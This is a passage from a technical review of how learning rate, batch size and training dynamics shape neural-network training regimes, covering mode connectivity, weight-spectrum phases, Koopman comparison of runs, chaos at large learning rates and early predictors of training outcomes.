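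A simple instability would make the copies separate exponentially, as two runs do on a fixed quadratic beyond its stability limit, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially in these networks. Kwok and colleagues also reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other, because reordering changes the weights without changing the network's function. This did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might find an ordering that lowers them.

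### Do learning rate and batch size move the boundary?

By the small-step argument, if two copies start from the same weights and train on independent mini-batches, the difference between their weights after $n$ steps should have variance $2(\eta n)T\Sigma$, where $T=\eta/B$ is the temperature and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the examples' gradients. At the same $\eta n$, a lower temperature should keep the copies closer together and might end the early phase sooner. Curvature can then amplify the difference by an amount that depends on $\eta$ as well as on $T$.

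The evidence on learning rate fits this, though it is indirect. Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warm-up, when the learning rate rises, from 2 to 20 per cent of training, and the barriers shrank. A wider, shallower network reduced them more, and combining the two reduced them most, but some barrier always remained for changes at initialisation. Frankle and colleagues found a similar result for VGG-16 pruned to 1.5 per cent of its weights. With a peak rate of 0.1, copies became connected at step 1,000 without warm-up and from initialisation with a warm-up of 30,000 steps.

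*The Butterfly Effect* gives conflicting accounts of the effect of batch size. According to its main text, raising $B$ from 128 to 512 improves stability, but according to its appendix, larger batches lead to higher barriers. The comparison also changes the temperature and the training length. Both runs peak at $\eta=0.1$, so the $B=512$ run has a quarter of the temperature. It also trains for 10,000 steps (about 102 epochs), while the $B=128$ run trains for 25,000 steps (about 64 epochs).

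*Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that varying the batch size had no significant effect, although Kwok and colleagues and *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) both cite it for the claim that larger batches help connectivity. The study copied networks only at initialisation. Copies of its basic network, which has one hidden layer, were already connected, with a test-error barrier of 0.05 percentage points at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.02 with warm-up. These barriers are too small for the experiment to detect a shift in the boundary.

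The main experiments in these studies used momentum, a changing learning rate or both, so they do not measure how the end of the early phase shifts with $\eta$ and $B$ under plain SGD. A direct test would copy runs at many steps $k$ over a grid of constant learning rates and batch sizes, including pairs with the same $\eta/B$. If the early phase ended at the same $\eta k$ for equal ratios, mini-batch noise would be setting its end. If that $\eta k$ changed with $\eta$ at a fixed ratio, the length of the steps would matter too.

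### The moment of the intervention

An intervention tests the state of a run only at the moment of the change. The same increase in learning rate causes larger jitter before batch sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ and a catapult afterwards, so one test can't classify a whole run. The altered run also doesn't show what would have happened if training had used the new settings from the start. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered $\eta$ midway, full-batch sharpness rose again, but it settled below the level it reaches when training uses the smaller rate throughout.

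Two runs with the same stability limit can also take different paths. At $B=4$, Andreyev and colleagues compared plain SGD at $\eta=0.01$ with SGD using momentum of 0.9 at $\eta=0.001$, which has the same effective learning rate. Sharpness settled at about the same level in both runs, but the weights did not follow the same path.

A barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't rule out a curved path of low loss, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all of their networks. The barrier is measured after the copies have trained further, so its size depends on everything that happens after the copying as well as on the state at step $k$.

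Stability does not always increase with training time either. Kwok and colleagues copied the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and trained the copies on new tasks with AdamW. On two of the tasks, which both test whether one text follows from or answers another, the copies with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

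## Classifying runs by weight spectra, dynamical comparison and trained predictors

Most of the regime boundaries described so far depend on someone inspecting a plot or picking a threshold. Several groups have tried to replace that step with a calculation that classifies a run from its weights, its trajectory or early measurements. Such a class corresponds to a training regime only if it changes with the learning rate or the batch size, and few of these studies vary both.

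### Spectra of weight matrices

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs along different directions, and their distribution is the layer's spectrum. Random matrix theory predicts this spectrum before training. If $W$ is large and its entries are independent with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the longer side of the matrix, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. This distribution lies between $\sigma^2(1-\sqrt r)^2$ and $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt r)^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the shorter side to the longer. For $\sigma=1$ and $r=1/2$, the range is 0.09 to 2.9. If a trained layer that started this way has an eigenvalue of 10, training must have produced it.

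Martin and Mahoney built a classification on such departures in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Its only input is a layer's weights, so it needs no data and no loss curve. They distinguish five main phases:

1. random-like, in which the spectrum still fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve;
2. bleeding-out, in which some eigenvalues lie just beyond the upper edge;
3. bulk and spikes, in which a few large eigenvalues stand well clear of the rest;
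4. bulk-decay, in which the edge itself blurs;
5. heavy-tailed, in which the spectrum falls off roughly as a power law and has no clear edge.

A sixth, degenerate phase covers layers in which many eigenvalues collapse to zero. Martin and Mahoney tested whether training settings move a layer between phases by retraining one small network with progressively smaller batches, keeping the other settings fixed. The spectra changed from random-like at large batches to heavy-tailed at very small ones.

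The learning rate stayed fixed, so the heavy tails could depend on either the batch size or the temperature. A network with a random-like spectrum may still have learned something, because a network in the lazy regime can fit its data while its spectrum hardly changes.

### Temperature against the size of the initial weights

*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* tracks the weight spectrum during training and relates it to temperature. The experiment used a teacher and a student network of the same shape, with 3 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 tanh neurons, and one output. The student's first and last weight matrices were copied from the teacher, and only the 16-by-32 matrix between them was trained, using squared error, so the experimenters knew which eigenvalues it should reach.

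Every run took 100,000 steps of plain SGD with $B=4$, on a training set of typically 4,000 examples. The learning rate ranged from 1/8 to 256, so the temperature ranged from 1/32 to 64. The scale $\sigma$ of the student's initial weights also ranged from 1/8 to 256. Each combination had 100 runs, each with its own teacher. The study expected three phases from the start, by analogy with magnetic materials, and told them apart with several measurements on test data. In this table, "features" are the outputs of the last hidden layer:

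| Phase | Settings | Test loss | Final features correlated with initial ones | Features aligned with the target | Eigenvalues of the trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Low $T$, small initial weights | Low | No | Strongly | Move to the teacher's values |
| Jammed | Low $T$, large initial weights | High | Yes | Poorly | Widely spread, change slowly |
| High-temperature | High $T$ | High | No | Not at all | Keep spreading apart |

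Test loss alone can't distinguish the jammed phase from the high-temperature phase, because networks fail to learn in both. The correlation between initial and final features can, because a jammed network stays close to its starting state while a high-temperature network quickly becomes uncorrelated with it.

The jammed phase comes from the shape of the tanh function, which is flat for large inputs. When a neuron's inputs are Gaussian with a variance below 1/2, its outputs cluster around zero. Above 1/2, the distribution of outputs splits into two peaks that move towards $-1$ and $1$ as the variance grows, where the gradient vanishes. The variance of the inputs grows with $\sigma^2$, so the boundary is at the same initial scale at every temperature. The phases could look different with ReLU neurons, which are flat on only one side.

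The boundary of the high-temperature phase depends on the average gap $S$ between neighbouring eigenvalues. Gradient noise makes eigenvalues repel one another, while the average gradient pulls them towards their targets. Without its random part, the equation for the gap is

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=K+\frac{VT}{S},$$

where $K$ is the pull, which is negative near a minimum, and $V$ measures the variance of the gradients. If $K$ and $V$ were constant, the gap would always settle at $VT/|K|$. Endless spreading therefore requires the pull to weaken or the noise to strengthen as the gap widens. At the highest temperature and the smallest initial weights, the range of the eigenvalues grew from about 0.04 to about a million.

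To draw the boundary, the study measured $K$ and $V$ at the end of each run and counted the run as converged if $T$ divided by the initial gap was below $|K|/V$. The line where 68 per cent of runs passed this test closely follows the edge of the high-temperature region on the map of feature correlations. The test can classify settings only after the runs finish, so it can't predict a good temperature.

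All the runs used the same batch size, so the diagram doesn't show whether the limit is on temperature or on the learning rate. Learning broke down at a temperature of about 1, or $\eta\approx4$. Repeating the runs at $B=16$ would show whether the boundary moves to $\eta\approx16$.

### Comparing runs as dynamical systems

Spectra describe the weights at one moment. A different approach asks whether two whole runs follow equivalent rules of motion, even if their weights and losses look nothing alike. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, borrow a definition of equivalence from dynamical systems theory called topological conjugacy. Two update rules $T_1$ and $T_2$ are conjugate if some reversible relabelling $h$ of the states turns one into the other:

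$$h(T_1(x))=T_2(h(x)).$$

Updating and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then updating. For instance, one rule might halve a Celsius reading at each step, and another might halve a Fahrenheit reading and add 16. Both rules describe the same process, and $h$ is the usual conversion formula.

Two linear rules can be related by a linear relabelling only if they have the same eigenvalues, because eigenvalues set how fast each component grows or decays. This holds only if the relabelling is smooth in both directions. If continuity were enough, squaring would turn a rule that halves a positive number into one that quarters it, and the two would count as equivalent despite their different speeds. Redman and colleagues' formal definition requires only continuity, but their test compares eigenvalues and so applies the stricter standard.

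The Koopman operator gives a linear description of nonlinear dynamics, such as those of neural network training. It tracks how measurements of a system change over time, instead of how the state itself changes. Suppose $x$ becomes $0.5x$ at each step and $y$ becomes $0.8y+x^2$. The rule for $y$ isn't linear, but if one also includes $z=x^2$, which becomes $0.25z$, all three quantities follow a linear rule with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The Koopman operator is the linear rule that advances every possible measurement at once. In practice, researchers have to approximate it with a small number of measurements.

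The method works as follows:

1. Record the weights between the last hidden layer and the output at every step, for ten copies of a network that start from almost the same weights and see the same mini-batches.
2. Join each snapshot with the snapshots from several neighbouring steps, which gives the linear fit more measurements.
3. Find the matrix that best predicts each joined snapshot from the one before it, by least squares, and keep its ten leading eigenvalues.
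4. Pair these eigenvalues with those of another run so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This total is a form of the Wasserstein distance.

An eigenvalue with magnitude below 1 means decay, one with magnitude above 1 means growth, and a complex one means oscillation. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the eigenvalues, which is an advantage over comparing the weights directly.

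To judge whether a distance is large, Redman and colleagues randomly swap the members of each matched pair between the two runs 100 times and count how often the recomputed distance is at least as large as the true one. They take a low percentage to mean that the runs differ. But swapping a pair's members leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the shuffled sets always have a matching as good as the original one. The recomputed distance therefore can't exceed the true one, and the percentage counts only ties. Two similar sets of closely spaced eigenvalues could produce few ties, so a low percentage is weaker evidence than an ordinary significance test would give.

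As a check, the method was tested on two optimisation algorithms known to be equivalent after a change of variables. Their eigenvalues largely overlapped, and 25 per cent of the shuffles tied. An unrelated algorithm, the bisection method, had complex eigenvalues and produced no ties with either.

In their experiment closest to vanilla SGD, Redman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST for one epoch, at $\eta=0.1$ and $B=60$. The eigenvalues for 5 and 40 hidden neurons did not overlap, while those for 10 were much closer to those for 40. The researchers infer that widening the network from 5 to 10 neurons changes its dynamics, and that further widening mostly adds capacity. The shuffle test showed the same pattern (55 per cent ties for 5 against 40 neurons, 81 per cent for 10 against 40), but the result was not significant. The joined snapshots also covered 64 steps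 for the narrowest network and only 8 for the widest, which could itself shift the eigenvalues.

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights provide a more useful baseline. Among 25 such networks with 40 neurons, the distances between pairs were typically about as large as the distance between widths 10 and 40, so by this measure changing the width had no more effect than changing the random seed.

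Redman and colleagues also looked for the early phase of training in two convolutional networks, LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They divided the first epoch into windows of 100 steps and compared the eigenvalues of every pair of windows. In both networks, the first window differed most from the others, and the dynamics became similar from one window to the next after about 700 steps. Between steps 100 and 700, ResNet-20 changed more than LeNet. The timing roughly agrees with the experiments on pruned networks by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, but Redman and colleagues trained with Adam, so the step counts aren't directly comparable and are weak evidence about plain SGD.

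None of these comparisons varied the learning rate or the batch size. The method could help find regimes because it requires no assumption about where they lie. Applied to a grid of $\eta$ and $B$, it could test whether runs at equal temperature have equivalent dynamics, which is a stronger claim than equal final accuracy. However, the theorem behind it applies when both runs settle towards stable points, and a finite list of eigenvalues can't represent chaotic motion. Redman and colleagues argue that useful training probably avoids chaos, but there is some evidence against this at large learning rates.

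### Chaos at large learning rates

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state keep growing exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) tests for chaos in the training of a network with only 83 weights, which classifies iris flowers into three species from four measurements. It compares learning rates of 0.01, 1 and 5 using full-batch gradient descent on 120 flowers, so it does not test the effects of batch size or noise.

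For each starting point they made several copies, moved each weight by at most $10^{-8}$ and tracked the distance $d$ between the copies and the original. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of exponential separation,

$$\Lambda=\frac1\tau\ln\frac{d(\tau)}{d(0)},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps before the distance stops growing. A clearly positive value means that small differences grow exponentially.

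At $\eta=0.01$ the loss fell steadily, and the copies drifted apart slowly and irregularly, without an exponential phase, however small the initial change was. At $\eta=1$ the loss jumped about but still reached near zero. The distance between copies grew exponentially early in training, at an average rate of 0.33 per step, so it doubled about every two steps. The average is over 500 starting points, excluding the roughly 10 per cent for which the exponential fit was poor or the rate was below 0.05. Excluding them raises the average slightly.

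At $\eta=5$ the network learned almost nothing and was usually no better than guessing. The loss alternated between cycling among three narrow ranges and looking random. In one of the random-looking stretches, the separation measured from the loss curve was exponential from some starting points but not significantly so from others. Danovski and colleagues found that a few weights produced most of the irregular motion, while the rest stayed constant.

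They describe $\eta=1$ as the edge of stability based on the shape of the loss curve and on earlier studies, not on measured sharpness. An early burst of separation isn't proof of chaos, because chaos in the strict sense would require the separation to continue, and these runs eventually reach a low loss. The burst does show that a run can be very sensitive to its starting weights and still train well.

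A check on MNIST, with about 50,000 weights and 5,000 images, also showed early exponential separation at learning rates between about 0.1 and 5. At $\eta=1$ this happened even though the loss fell steadily, so the boundary is at a lower learning rate by this measure than by the loss curve. Kwok and colleagues saw no exponential separation in residual networks trained with mini-batches at rates up to 0.1, but the networks and settings are too different for the results to conflict.

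### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

Another approach is to train a separate model to recognise outcomes. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, collected 23,788 runs and tested whether a run's outcome can be predicted from its first few epochs. They trained an 18-layer residual network, a small convolutional network and a two-layer fully connected network on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Each run used SGD at a constant learning rate for at most 15 epochs.

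This study varied both the learning rate, sampled on a logarithmic scale over several orders of magnitude, and the batch size, sampled from a set of powers of two. It also varied the strength of weight decay and the use of batch normalisation. After a first round of broad sampling, a simple classifier estimated the boundary between successful and failed runs, and about half the settings in a second round came from near that boundary. This oversamples difficult cases, so the failure rates are higher than in an ordinary sweep.

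A run succeeded if its final test accuracy reached a preset threshold (45 per cent for the residual network on CIFAR-10 and 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST), failed if it finished below the threshold, and diverged if the loss overflowed. Across the six combinations, 60 to 67 per cent of runs succeeded, 19 to 34 per cent failed and 3 to 15 per cent diverged. A separate task was to predict whether a run would end in the better half of its group.

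The predictor was a set of gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the four settings, the training loss and accuracy after each epoch, and internal measurements including the growth of the weight norm since initialisation and the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. For each sampled weight, this ratio is the gradient's mean over several mini-batches divided by its standard deviation. Naik and colleagues tested the predictor on a fifth of the configurations, which they had set aside before building any predictors.

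The area under the ROC curve measures how well the predictor separates runs that end badly (by failing or diverging) from successful ones. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across the six combinations, the area was between 0.986 and 0.998 after one epoch and between 0.991 and 0.999 after five. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, the predictor missed 19 of 289 bad runs after five epochs and wrongly flagged about 12 of 493 good ones. The missed runs typically looked moderately successful for five epochs, then levelled off just below the threshold or collapsed to the level of guessing.

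These scores overstate how well the method would work on new settings. The thousands of runs vary only four settings, and half of the second round is concentrated near one boundary, so many test configurations have close neighbours in the training data. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this but can't say how much it raises the scores. They also didn't repeat any configuration with a different random seed, so the data don't show how often the same settings lead to different outcomes.

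For the residual network on CIFAR-10, adding the four settings to the loss and accuracy curves reduced the model's average error in predicting final accuracy from about 7.5 percentage points to about 4.0. Without the settings, adding the internal measurements always helped, but sometimes only slightly. It raised the share of the variance in final accuracy that the model explained by 6 percentage points for the residual network and by 0.5 for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST.

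The predictor is accurate, but the study doesn't report the shape of the boundary it learns in the plane of $\eta$ and $B$, so the result doesn't show whether failure follows a limit on the learning rate or on temperature. Comparing the many pairs of runs in the data that have similar $\eta/B$ but different batch sizes could answer that question.

### What the classes depend on

The choice of measurements determines which runs are grouped together. In an extreme case, *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La Quang, Ugail and colleagues, 2026) sorted nine runs into training states using statistics of the average activation in four layers, with formulas designed for brain recordings. One score measures long-range correlation over epochs and peaks at a preset value of 0.7, which is associated with wakefulness in brain research. The score separated CIFAR-10 runs from CIFAR-100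 runs for 11 of 16 parameter choices, and failed only when the preset value was 0.5. The classification also put a pretrained vision transformer with 89.3 per cent accuracy in the same state as a 152-layer residual network with 68.6 per cent. Each configuration was run once, with momentum and a fixed batch size, so these states provide no evidence about learning-rate or batch-size regimes.

None of these methods determines the number of classes from the data. The temperature diagram began with three expected phases, and Naik and colleagues fixed their thresholds before training. With a budget of 15 epochs, a run can end below the threshold because its learning rate is too small to finish in time or so large that learning collapses, so the "failed" class can mix opposite causes. Koopman comparison doesn't need a preset number of classes, but researchers still have to decide how small the distance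 between two runs must be for them to count as equivalent.

Predictors trained on one network also transfer unevenly to others. Naik and colleagues applied each predictor to the other five combinations without retraining, using the median accuracy of each group to define its better half. The score for picking out the better half was at least 0.979 in both directions between the two convolutional architectures. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.716 from the residual network to the fully connected one, but 0.935 in the reverse direction. The same pair transferred well both ways on Fashion-MNIST, and they have no confirmed explanation for the difference.

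Changing the dataset caused a different problem. When the residual network's predictor, trained on CIFAR-10, was applied to Fashion-MNIST, its average error in final accuracy rose to 31 points, compared with 3.8 for a predictor trained on Fashion-MNIST. It had not learned what accuracy to expect on the easier images, but it still scored 0.922 at identifying the better half of the runs. A fixed accuracy threshold learned on one dataset would therefore misplace the boundary on another, even where the order of the runs is largely right.
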